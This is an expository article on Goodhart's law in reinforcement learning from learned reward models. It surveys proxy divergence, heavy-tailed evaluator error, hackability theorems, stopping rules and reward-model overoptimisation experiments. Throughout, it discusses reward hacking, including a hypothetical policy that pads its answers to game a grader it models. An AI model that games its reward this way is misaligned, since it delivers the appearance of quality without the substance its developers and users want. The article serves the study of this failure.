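# Goodhart's law in learned reward signals: gaming, proxy divergence, and whether they separate in trained policies

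## Proxy rewards and the two mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to lose its connection with what it measures once people use it for control. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 while writing about monetary policy, and others later applied it to education, management and public administration. In machine learning, the law describes a common training failure. Developers often cannot write down what they want a model to do, so they train it to raise a score that stands in for it. Past some point, the score may keep rising while the results stay the same or get worse.

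Two mechanisms can produce this failure. The first is gaming, in which someone being measured learns how the score works and raises it without doing what its designers wanted. The second, called proxy divergence here, occurs when the score stops tracking the goal as it rises, because it was an imperfect proxy from the start. This can happen without anyone knowing that the score exists. The two are fairly easy to tell apart when an office sets a target and people respond to it, but much harder to tell apart in a neural network, because training on a score can leave information about the scorer inside the network.

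### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Around 1970 the Bank of England asked Goodhart to find out whether incomes and interest rates predicted how much money people would hold. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the relationship looked quite stable for both narrow money and a broader aggregate, £M3. The Bank used his result as one argument for lifting direct controls on credit, since a stable relationship meant that interest rates alone could limit money growth. Broad money then grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than its equation implied, and that equation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated, though the one for narrow money held up. Similar equations became unreliable in most developed countries, and Goodhart noticed that the worst breakdown was almost always in the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

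Goodhart turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. In the usual wording, repeated in Goodhart (2006), an observed "statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

Goodhart's explanation for why the relationship broke down in the original case is that, once the controls had gone, banks competed for deposits by offering much better rates, to the point where some borrowers could arguably profit by taking a loan and putting the money straight back on deposit. This explanation doesn't involve anyone gaming £M3. Banks and borrowers wanted profit, and would presumably have behaved the same way if the Bank had never looked at £M3.

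Selection may also contribute. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an uncredited first-person post on a central-banking blog, apparently by Goodhart himself, says that each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate with the most stable record until then. The best performer among several noisy candidates has usually been partly lucky, so some disappointment should be expected afterwards even if nobody changes their behaviour. The post also discusses incentives, noting that people adjust to meet a target and that authorities who have set one may ignore manipulation so they can claim success.

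Later writers interested in accountability reworded the law. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, stated it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on the auditing of British universities, contains the wording that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

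In Goodhart's formulation, a relationship between two quantities tends to break down because someone tries to use it for control. In Strathern's, a single measure goes bad because it has become a target, which suggests that people know about the target and aim at it. Someone who had read only Strathern's version might conclude that a secret target is safe, but Goodhart's version doesn't support that conclusion.

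In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society bases its decisions on a quantitative indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it monitors. He gave the example of achievement tests, which he considered useful indicators under normal teaching but much less useful once teachers teach for the scores. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, writes that Campbell was concerned with participants who exploit metrics, while Goodhart was concerned with inferences that fail when the rules change.

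In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made a more theoretical argument. People choose their behaviour in response to the current policy, so an equation fitted to their past behaviour describes their response to the old policy. A new policy changes their behaviour and therefore the equation. Goodhart regards this "Lucas critique" as the serious analytical side of his own quip. The people in Lucas's argument know the rules and adapt to them, but they need not intend to fool the government, so his critique covers both gaming and much innocent adjustment.

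### How training against a reward model works

In machine learning, a policy is a trained model viewed as a rule for turning inputs into outputs or actions. A chatbot, for example, turns a prompt into an answer. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers score answers using judgements.

They begin by showing raters, who may be people or another AI model, two answers to the same prompt and recording which one each rater prefers. They then fit a second network, the reward model, to these choices. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number r(x, y). The usual assumption in fitting it, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

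σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. Fitting adjusts the network until these probabilities match the recorded choices as well as possible. Those choices cover only the kinds of answer that raters saw. The network still scores any other text, but the data provide no check on those scores.

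The last step optimizes the policy's answers for high scores. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, over many rounds. In best-of-n sampling, developers instead draw n answers from an unchanged policy and keep the one with the highest score.

The proxy reward is the score that this process raises, and the evaluator is whatever produces that score. In programming tasks the evaluator is often a set of coded tests rather than a learned reward model, and findings about one do not automatically carry over to the other. The true goal has no score, so experimenters choose a better or more expensive measure, such as fresh human ratings or a larger reward model, and treat it as the truth. They keep this gold reward, which is still a stand-in for the true goal, out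 of training and track how it changes as the proxy reward rises.

They also need a measure of how hard the process has pushed, or how much optimisation pressure it has applied. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance, of the optimised policy π from its starting policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over answers y drawn from π.

It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as π puts its probability on answers that π₀ would rarely have given. (It is not a distance in the strict sense, since swapping the two policies changes the value.)

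The KL distance between best-of-n sampling and the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or at most that if answers can repeat or tie in proxy score. The derivation assumes no ties and ranks all the answers that the starting policy might give by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The best of n draws then has density n·u^(n−1) at rank u, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. The result is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so the distance only about triples when the number of samples grows roughly sixtyfold.

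Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point. Developers often limit this movement by training the policy to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL distance from the start, where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL distance is a limited measure of optimisation pressure, however, because two policies at the same distance may have moved in quite different directions.

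### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician working on AI alignment, proposed in 2017 that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave them a simple formal setting. A regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and permits only states of the world where M is above some threshold. In training, the regulator is the developers and their training process together, M is the proxy reward, and G is the goal that the gold reward estimates. Best-of-n comes very close to this threshold rule.

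Suppose raters compare answers to everyday questions, and nearly all the answers are between 50 and 250 words long. In that range, the longer answer is usually better because it leaves less out. A reward model trained on the raters' choices therefore gives longer answers higher scores.

**Regressional** failure is the mildest of the four. Selecting for an imperfect metric means selecting partly for the goal and partly for the metric's error. Some top-scoring answers will be excellent and others merely long, so their scores will on average overestimate their quality. In the simplest version, where the metric is the goal plus random noise, harder selection still improves the result, but by less than it raises the score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric.

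**Extremal** failure occurs when selection pushes into regions where the earlier relationship between the metric and the goal does not hold. The metric may rest on too simple a model, such as a straight line fitted to a nearly straight part of a curve. The world may also work differently in those regions. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. Similarly, "longer is better" may be roughly true of answers between 50 and 250 words. At 900 words the additional text repeats itself and buries the answer, but the reward model, which has no data from that range, may still give longer answers higher scores.

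Neither of these needs anybody to know how the scoring works, so both belong to proxy divergence. The next section gives the formulas.

**Adversarial** failure, which corresponds to gaming, involves an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. The agent may act in advance, knowing that the regulator will later select on the metric, or it may find an easy way to earn a reward that the regulator has tied to the metric. The standard example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras, though Manheim and Garrabrant seem to doubt that the story is true.

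The correspondence is slightly loose. The taxonomy classifies cases by whether the agent has different goals, whereas gaming, as used here, means that the behaviour occurs because the agent knows or models how it is scored. A cobra breeder meets both conditions, but a trained policy might well encode what its evaluator accepts without having anything that deserves to be called a goal.

**Causal** failure is hard to classify because it can occur with or without gaming. It arises when someone intervenes on a system, rather than selecting among the states it already produces, and the intervention breaks the link between metric and goal. Manheim gives the example of a classroom where students who sit near the front usually get better grades. If a teacher moves the weakest students to the front, the relationship will probably disappear, even though no student has gamed the metric. If the teacher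 instead announces that part of the grade will depend on where students sit, the students respond by gaming the rule, and grades become a worse measure of learning.

Manheim and Garrabrant face the same ambiguity with a teacher who alters test scores. They classify this as a causal failure if the teacher is the regulator, and as a different case if the teacher is an agent regulated by someone else. The causal label describes how the link between proxy and goal broke, but not whether anyone broke it in order to score well.

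### Long answers, with and without gaming

Thoroughness makes an answer both longer and better. If developers apply best-of-n with a modest n to an ordinary model's drafts, the longest drafts will mostly be long because they are thorough. Reinforcement learning, however, can strengthen anything that adds words, including restating the question or adding a summary nobody asked for. Length then rises for reasons other than thoroughness, which is a causal failure in the taxonomy. This could happen in two ways.

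In the version with proxy divergence, the policy starts out writing about 150 words per answer, with some variation in length. Longer answers score higher, so each update strengthens whatever habits produced them. The average climbs to 250 words, and the answers improve. The reward model still adds points for length after that, so the average climbs to 400 words even though the extra words no longer help. The policy doesn't need to represent a grader for this to happen. Some of the same drift would occur if developers ran best-of-n with a very large n on a fixed model.

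In the gaming version, the policy has information that graders prefer longer answers, which may come from text about how people rate chatbots or from its own training. It has a complete answer at 250 words but pads it to 400 because padding raises the score. If the same policy had good evidence that the current grader preferred short answers, it would stop at 250, whereas a policy that padded only out of habit would keep padding.

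Both policies end up at 400 words, and their answers could match word for word. If they do, their proxy and gold rewards also match, and their KL distances from the starting policy could too. Researchers would call either case reward hacking, the general term for obtaining a high proxy reward while failing the intended task. The policies differ in what they would have done under another grader, which a record of their answers under this one does not show.

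A case between these two may be the most common. After enough updates, a policy's habit of writing long answers reflects what the reward model accepts. The policy then has knowledge of the evaluator in a sense, even if it has no internal representation of a grader with preferences. Whether padding from this habit counts as gaming depends on what it means for a policy to "know" what the evaluator accepts, and on whether any experiment could distinguish such a habit from the use of an internal representation of the grader.

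## How a proxy parts from its goal as its score rises

The simplest model of an imperfect proxy is the goal plus random error, M = G + X, where M is the proxy, G the goal and X the error. If X is independent of G, so that good and bad outputs are equally likely to be overrated, this is the regressional failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. If G and X are also Gaussian, the expected value of G never falls as M rises. For it to fall, at least one of these assumptions must be false, and how far it falls depends on which.

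### Gaussian noise

Let G and X be Gaussian with means of zero. Among outputs with proxy score m, the average goal is then

m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)).

The predicted goal value is the proxy score multiplied by the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If the goal has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.25, that share is 0.8, so a proxy score of 3 predicts a goal value of 2.4 and an error of 0.6.

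Harder selection widens this gap but still improves the goal value. With these variances, the output chosen by best-of-16 sampling has an average proxy score of 1.97 and an average goal value of 1.58, while best-of-1,000 gives 3.62 and 2.90. The overestimate nearly doubles, from 0.39 to 0.72. A noisier evaluator would shrink the fraction, but no amount of noise can make it negative, because variances are positive.

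Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption while keeping the Gaussians. If c is the covariance between goal and error, then among outputs scoring above a high threshold m the average goal is approximately

m × (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(X) + 2c),

which has the same fraction as before when c is zero. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, and this keeps the top of the fraction positive. Without that assumption it can be negative: variances of 1 and 4 with a covariance of −1.5 give −0.25, so the goal falls as the score rises. But Var(G) + c is also the covariance between the goal and the proxy. If it is negative, the proxy ran against the goal from the start, and nobody would have chosen it. A Gaussian proxy that is any use to begin with therefore never turns harmful.

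### A line fitted too narrowly, and a change of regime

The Gaussian model has one straight line relating proxy to goal everywhere. In extremal failure, that line stops being right further out.

A line fitted on too narrow a range is easy to reproduce with the example of long answers. Let x be an answer's length in hundreds of words, and suppose that its true quality is 6x − x², which peaks at 300 words. Raters see only answers of 50 to 250 words, spread evenly over that range. The best straight line through what they see is about 1.9 + 3x, and its correlation with quality there is about 0.985. If training then pushes the length up, the two come apart:

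| Length in words | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 6.4 | 6.75 |
| 250 | 9.4 | 8.75 |
| 300 | 10.9 | 9 |
| 400 | 13.9 | 8 |
| 600 | 19.9 | 0 |
| 900 | 28.9 | −27 |

A careful developer might have caught this, since the data already bend slightly away from the line. A change of regime gives no such warning. Suppose instead that quality equals x up to 500 words, that the app cuts off longer answers at that point, and that an answer missing its conclusion has quality 1. Drafts range evenly from 100 to 500 words, except for 1 in 1,000 that is longer. A proxy that rewards length makes no mistakes on drafts within the limit.

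A single draft then has an average quality of 3.0. Best-of-10 raises the average to 4.6, because it usually selects a long draft that still fits. Best-of-1,000 lowers it to 2.5, because 63% of batches contain an overlong draft, which always gets the highest proxy score. The policy is the same in all three cases, but more draws make it more likely that the selected draft is one where the proxy is wrong.

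### When large errors are common

A proxy can also fail without any bend in its relationship to the goal, if very large errors are common enough. This depends on the tail of the error distribution, which is how fast the probability of an error above x shrinks as x grows. A Gaussian tail is light, shrinking roughly like exp(−x²/2). A power-law tail is heavy; if it shrinks like 1/x³, for example, doubling x makes an error above x only eight times rarer.

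In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the effect of keeping only outputs that score above a threshold, then raising the threshold. They first assume that the goal's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the proxy's error is independent of the goal.

If the error has an exponential tail, which is between the two above, the average goal value rises for a while and then levels off. Exponential errors are memoryless, so however large an error must be to clear the threshold, its expected excess beyond that point is the same. Once the threshold is high enough, the scores of candidates that clear it therefore give no information about their quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless but harmless.

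With power-law error, the average goal value of the selected outputs first rises as the score threshold rises, then falls back towards 1/2, its value without selection. A poor output needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, and the larger the error needed, the more a power-law error tends to exceed it. Poor outputs that pass therefore tend to do so by a wider margin than good ones. As a result, the very highest scores lean towards worse outputs, and score and goal become negatively correlated among the selected outputs, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law.

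A proxy can part from its goal early, even when the two are highly correlated. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, trouble may start once the share of outputs kept falls to about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal over all outputs. With a correlation of 0.99, keeping less than the top 14% could already do harm, and keeping the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. If the error were Gaussian, a correlation of 0.99 would keep proxy and goal usefully correlated down to roughly the top one in 50 billion. A correlation measured on ordinary outputs is therefore weak evidence of safety unless one also knows the tail of the error distribution.

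When the error is independent of the goal, a better output is always at least as likely to pass the score threshold as a worse one, because it needs less upward error to get there. The average goal value of the selected outputs can therefore fall from its peak, but never below the average for unselected outputs.

That floor disappears when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, so the proxy looks equally reliable throughout, but the error has a heavier tail for worse outputs. Raising the required proxy score then selects for outputs with the heaviest-tailed errors, and the average goal value falls without limit.

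Majka and El-Mhamdi work out a similar case in which the goal is positive with an average of 1, and large errors occur in low-quality outputs. If errors above x have probability 1/x², outputs scoring above a high threshold m have an average goal of about 1/m², or roughly 0.001 when m is 30. A lighter tail makes this worse. If the probability is 1/x³, the average goal falls like 1/m³, because in their construction a lighter tail means that an error of a given size can come only from even worse outputs. So heavier tails are generally worse when the error is independent of the goal, but can be better when it is not.

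The two papers define the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law differently. The earlier one uses the correlation between score and goal among the selected outputs, while the later one, by Majka and El-Mhamdi, looks mainly at where the average goal ends up. In the later paper, the goal stays short of its maximum in the weak form and falls to its minimum in the strong form. Majka and El-Mhamdi also add a benign form, in which the correlation fades to zero but the goal still reaches its maximum. Gaussian noise is an example. With a goal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the correlation is 0.89 over all outputs and only about 0.46 within the top 0.1%, even though selecting harder still raises the average goal.

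| Goal | Error | Average goal as the bar rises | Form in El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Form in Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Independent, Gaussian | Rises without limit | Very weak | Benign |
| Between 0 and 1 | Independent, exponential | Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Between 0 and 1 | Independent, power-law | Rises, then returns to its starting average | Strong | Weak |
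| No lower limit | Power-law, heaviest for the worst outputs | Falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

The later definitions seem more useful for training because developers care about the quality of what they get, not how well the score ranks the last few candidates left after selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a small recommender system that adjusts its recommendations in response to a user's stated preferences, which drift towards whatever the user has already consumed. The proxy is the user's satisfaction as computed by a model that underestimates this drift, which is a plausible mistake. Across 100,000 candidate step sizes for the adjustments, the proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. But the step size that scored highest on the proxy scored only 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best step size.

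### High reward at almost no KL distance

A KL penalty is meant to keep a policy from going far wrong by keeping it close to its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely at this when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed.

Take the starting policy and pick out the outputs whose error exceeds some large number t. Suppose that together they have probability p. Now build a new policy that gives these outputs a larger total probability e, and scales everything else down to make room, without changing the relative probabilities inside either group. The KL distance between the new policy and the old one is

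e·log(e/p) + (1 − e)·log((1 − e)/(1 − p)).

Since e is larger than p, the second term is negative, so the cost is at most e·log(e/p). The average reward rises by about e·t or more. The trade-off depends on how rare the outputs were to begin with, and p enters this bound only through its logarithm.

With a power-law tail such as p = 1/t³, that logarithm grows slowly. If e = 1/(log t)², the penalty is about 3/log t, which goes to zero as t grows, while the gain of t/(log t)² grows without limit.

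| Error threshold t | Probability moved, e | KL cost, at most | Reward gained, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1% | 0.35 | 21 |
| 1 million | 0.52% | 0.19 | 5,200 |
| 1 trillion | 0.13% | 0.10 | 1.3 billion |

In the last row, more than 99.8% of outputs come from the same distribution as before, and the rest have enormous scores because of evaluator error. So if the goal has a light tail, its average barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. Their proof does not assume that goal and error are independent, and they extend it to language models because each token is added to the existing text and the reward depends only on the finished text.

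The same trick fails when the error is Gaussian. With variance 1, the original probability p of an error beyond t is roughly exp(−t²/2), so moving probability e beyond t requires a KL distance of about e·t²/2. Moving the same 2.1% beyond t = 1,000 would require over 10,000 nats, the unit of KL distance with natural logarithms. A KL limit of d therefore allows moving only about 2d/t² of the probability, which raises the average reward by about 2d/t, a gain that shrinks as t grows. The most that the average error can rise within the limit is √(2d), or about 0.6 for a limit of 0.19. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, for any light-tailed quantity, a bounded KL distance means a bounded average, and the gain shrinks to zero as the distance does.

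They also prove a reassuring result. If goal and error are both light-tailed and independent, and the goal has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty towards zero raises the average goal without limit. Independence does a lot of work here. They give a counterexample in which the error is zero on average at every level of quality and always light-tailed, but the evaluator makes errors only on middling outputs, those within one unit of the average. High scores then come mostly from overrated middling outputs, and the average goal stays bounded however high the bar. (The paper gives the limit as 0. Working it through gives 1, the top of the middling band, but the goal stops growing either way.)

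The catastrophic result concerns which policies exist, not whether training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to increase reward and KL distance together. They also checked the scores of two open reward models for heavy tails. One model's scores on random text looked approximately normal. So did those of the other, Starling 7B-alpha, on text from a chat model, though its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for adversarial inputs to Starling found some with higher scores, but the chat model would almost never write them. Making the best one 1% of outputs would increase KL distance by about 13 nats and average reward by about 0.02.

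That makes heavy tails an unlikely explanation for the falls in gold reward that experimenters have measured with learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that error and goal are dependent, and that high-error outputs have features people actively dislike. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so the tails could be heavier elsewhere.

### Almost every imperfect reward can mislead

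The results so far depend on the shape of the error. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether an imperfect proxy can be safe regardless of how it is optimised. They call two reward functions hackable on a given set of policies if the functions rank any two of those policies in opposite orders. If the set contains no such pair of policies, switching to one with a higher proxy score can never lower the score on the true goal.

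They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose cleaning each room is really worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but leaves out the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It may give unequal plans the same score, but it never reverses their order. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms together.

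Even the safe version stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 point, while cleaning only the attic, at random half of the time, is worth 0.5. The proxy that omits the kitchen scores them 0 and 0.5, which reverses their order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. They describe a policy by its visit counts, which are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. Each reward function is therefore a direction in the space of visit counts, and a policy has a higher value the further it lies along that direction. If two reward functions point in different directions and a policy can change slightly in every way, some small change raises its value under one reward function and lowers it under the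 other.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an open region, where every small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. Under these conditions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same result holds for the set of policies that come close to the maximum proxy reward and for the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both contain an open region.

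For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward function has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, any two non-constant rewards rank the policies in either the same order or reverse order. The paper also derives the main theorem as a special case of a broader one, which also covers planning with a slightly wrong model of the environment.

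The theorem may not strictly apply to language models, because it covers sets of policies that contain an open region. A network has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are texts it might have to continue, so the policies it can reach form a thin sheet inside the space of all policies, with no open region. Skalse and colleagues leave such sets mostly unresolved, giving one example that allows a non-trivial unhackable pair and one where their construction of such a pair fails. It would be surprising if a network's limitations removed every case in which the proxy rises while the true reward falls, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

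The definition of hackability is also very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true reward's ranking of a single pair of policies, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to encounter the pair. The definition even counts strange policies with low proxy reward and high true value, which do no harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem does establish that developers can't find a safe proxy merely by simplifying the true reward with care, so safety has to come from limits on the policies or on the optimisation.

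### Where the goal turns, and when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same picture to explain why the goal often rises first and falls later. For finite states and actions, the possible visit counts form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. An optimiser that climbs the proxy as steeply as possible moves straight in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then slides along that face in a direction that still raises the proxy until it hits another.

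The effect appears even in a policy with only two features, thoroughness and padding, which each range from −1 to 1 and start at 0. The true reward is 2 × thoroughness − padding, and the proxy is 2 × thoroughness + padding. Steepest ascent on the proxy raises thoroughness twice as fast as padding, so thoroughness reaches its maximum when padding is at 0.5. At that point the proxy is 2.5 and the true reward is 1.5. After that, only more padding can raise the proxy, which climbs to 3 while the true reward falls to 1.

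If the angle between the proxy and goal reward directions is under 90 degrees and the policy starts away from any face, the first stretch of optimisation always increases the goal reward. Each face the path then meets may turn it in a direction that lowers the goal reward. This risk is greater when the angle between the rewards is large, and it grows as optimisation continues because each successive stretch points further away from the proxy's direction.

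This gives a stopping rule for developers who know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. At each step, they divide the gain in proxy reward by the distance moved in the space of visit counts. To get the threshold, they project the proxy's reward vector into the space that visit counts can span and multiply the projected vector's length by sin θ. They stop before the first step where the ratio falls below this threshold, because continuing would lower at least one possible true reward within the angle.

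In the example, the angle is about 53 degrees and the proxy vector has length 2.24, so the threshold is 1.79. The proxy rises by 2.24 per unit along the first stretch and by 1 per unit along the second, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops at the corner, where the true reward is 1.5. If the developers had known that the angle was under 20 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.77 and they could have continued safely, because a true reward that close to the proxy would not decrease along the second stretch.

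If θ is an upper bound, the rule prevents any fall in the true reward. If the gain per unit of distance also never increases along the path, as in steepest ascent, the stopping point is the best on that path for the worst possible true reward. If θ is too small, the guarantee fails, and the result may be as bad as with no stopping rule.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on gridworlds, random environments and decision trees, using an exact solver and proxies made by blending the true reward with another random reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. That is a large loss given that about four in five experiments had no fall to prevent.

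In the comments under *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post that introduced the paper, one reader, whom others identify as John Wentworth, objected to the paper's starting assumption, a bound on the angle between proxy and goal. The reader argued that if a proxy stays within δ of the goal everywhere, maximising it gives a result at most 2δ below the goal's maximum, so approximation alone is harmless. In the standard examples, such as the bounty that led people to farm snakes, the proxy is not even roughly right once behaviour changes, and bounding the angle excludes this failure by assumption.

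One of the paper's authors partly agreed. The angle weighs all states and actions evenly, whereas people usually judge a proxy by the behaviour they have seen so far. Two rewards can look almost identical on that behaviour and still have a large angle between them. The theorem still holds in that case, but a developer who estimated θ from ordinary outputs would have far too much confidence in it. The line fitted to short answers has the same problem, which seems to be the main obstacle to using the rule on a real reward model.

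Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation, because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions under which the goal keeps improving. They may be right, but the theorems only establish what follows from each kind of error. Estimating how likely the strong form is would require measuring how often training produces each kind.

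None of these proofs depends on what the policy knows. The noise formula and the tail results concern how errors are distributed, the KL argument concerns how much probability each output gets, and the geometric results represent a policy only by how often it takes each action. A policy that pads its answers out of habit and one that pads to game the reward are therefore the same point in the polytope if they pad equally often, and the theorems imply the same fall in true reward for both.

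## Measurements of over-optimised reward models

Checking whether training has pushed a proxy too far requires judging the true quality of a policy's answers at many points during training, which takes many human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the need for these ratings by treating a large reward model's scores as the true quality. Their models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3 family and are long obsolete, but many later experiments copy the study's design. Gao and colleagues also made an unusually direct attempt to divide a measured fall in quality among the mechanisms of Goodhart's law.

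### A reward model in place of human raters

The gold reward came from a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, an early assistant that followed written instructions. Gao and colleagues had a policy write pairs of answers and labelled the answer in each pair that the gold model scored higher as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, kept 10% for validation, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

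They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters, though a few runs used one with 6 billion. They tested best-of-n up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they used PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Most of these runs had no penalty on KL distance from the starting policy. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

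This design measures the gap between proxy and gold cheaply, but it treats the gold model's mistakes as correct. The paper shows the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the selected answer is "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 30,000 it is a sentence about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored the wrong answer higher, so the experiment counts the change as an improvement. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is this kind of mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

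### The fitted curves

With both methods, the gold reward rises at first and later falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues describe the gold reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between methods and between reward models. Roughly, a larger a means optimisation helps more, and a larger b means the benefit wears off sooner.

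R peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, which is zero at d = a/2b. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/4b | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
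| Distance d where the whole gain is gone | a/b | e^(a/b) |
| KL distance there, relative to the peak | 4 times | about 7.4 times |

(The paper captions a chart of maximum best-of-n scores with a/2b, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold reward then peaks at a KL distance of 4 nats, or n of about 150, with a gain of one standard deviation. Losing the whole gain would take 16 nats, or n of about 24 million. Best-of-n would therefore need about 160,000 times as many samples to go from the peak to no gain, whereas reinforcement learning can cover such distances by running for longer.

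The reinforcement-learning peak is also much more sensitive to the coefficients. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it comes at 7.4 nats. Lowering b by a fifth, to 0.4, moves it to 20 nats, so a developer who made an error of that size would badly misjudge when to stop.

Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), before running the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula predicted the gold reward well in that larger experiment. They did not test the reinforcement learning formula in this way, though it extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried. That formula must be wrong near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

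Both best-of-n coefficients change smoothly with reward model size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a fits reward models of every size, and only b changes. In both cases b shrinks as the reward model grows, so a larger reward model can be optimised against further before the gold reward falls.

More data also helps, but less predictably. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved gold reward substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

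### Search method, policy size and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward, and also for the same loss from over-optimisation. Much of this difference disappears if one plots gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL distance. The two curves then look similar, although reinforcement learning has a wider gap between proxy and gold reward early on and reaches a higher peak gold reward.

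This similarity is some evidence against gaming as the main cause. Best-of-n never changes the policy, so the policy cannot have learned anything about the proxy during the search. If a fixed policy gives nearly the same curve, gold reward can also fall under reinforcement learning without the policy learning about the proxy. But the curves are averages, and the two methods could lose the same amount of gold reward by producing quite different answers.

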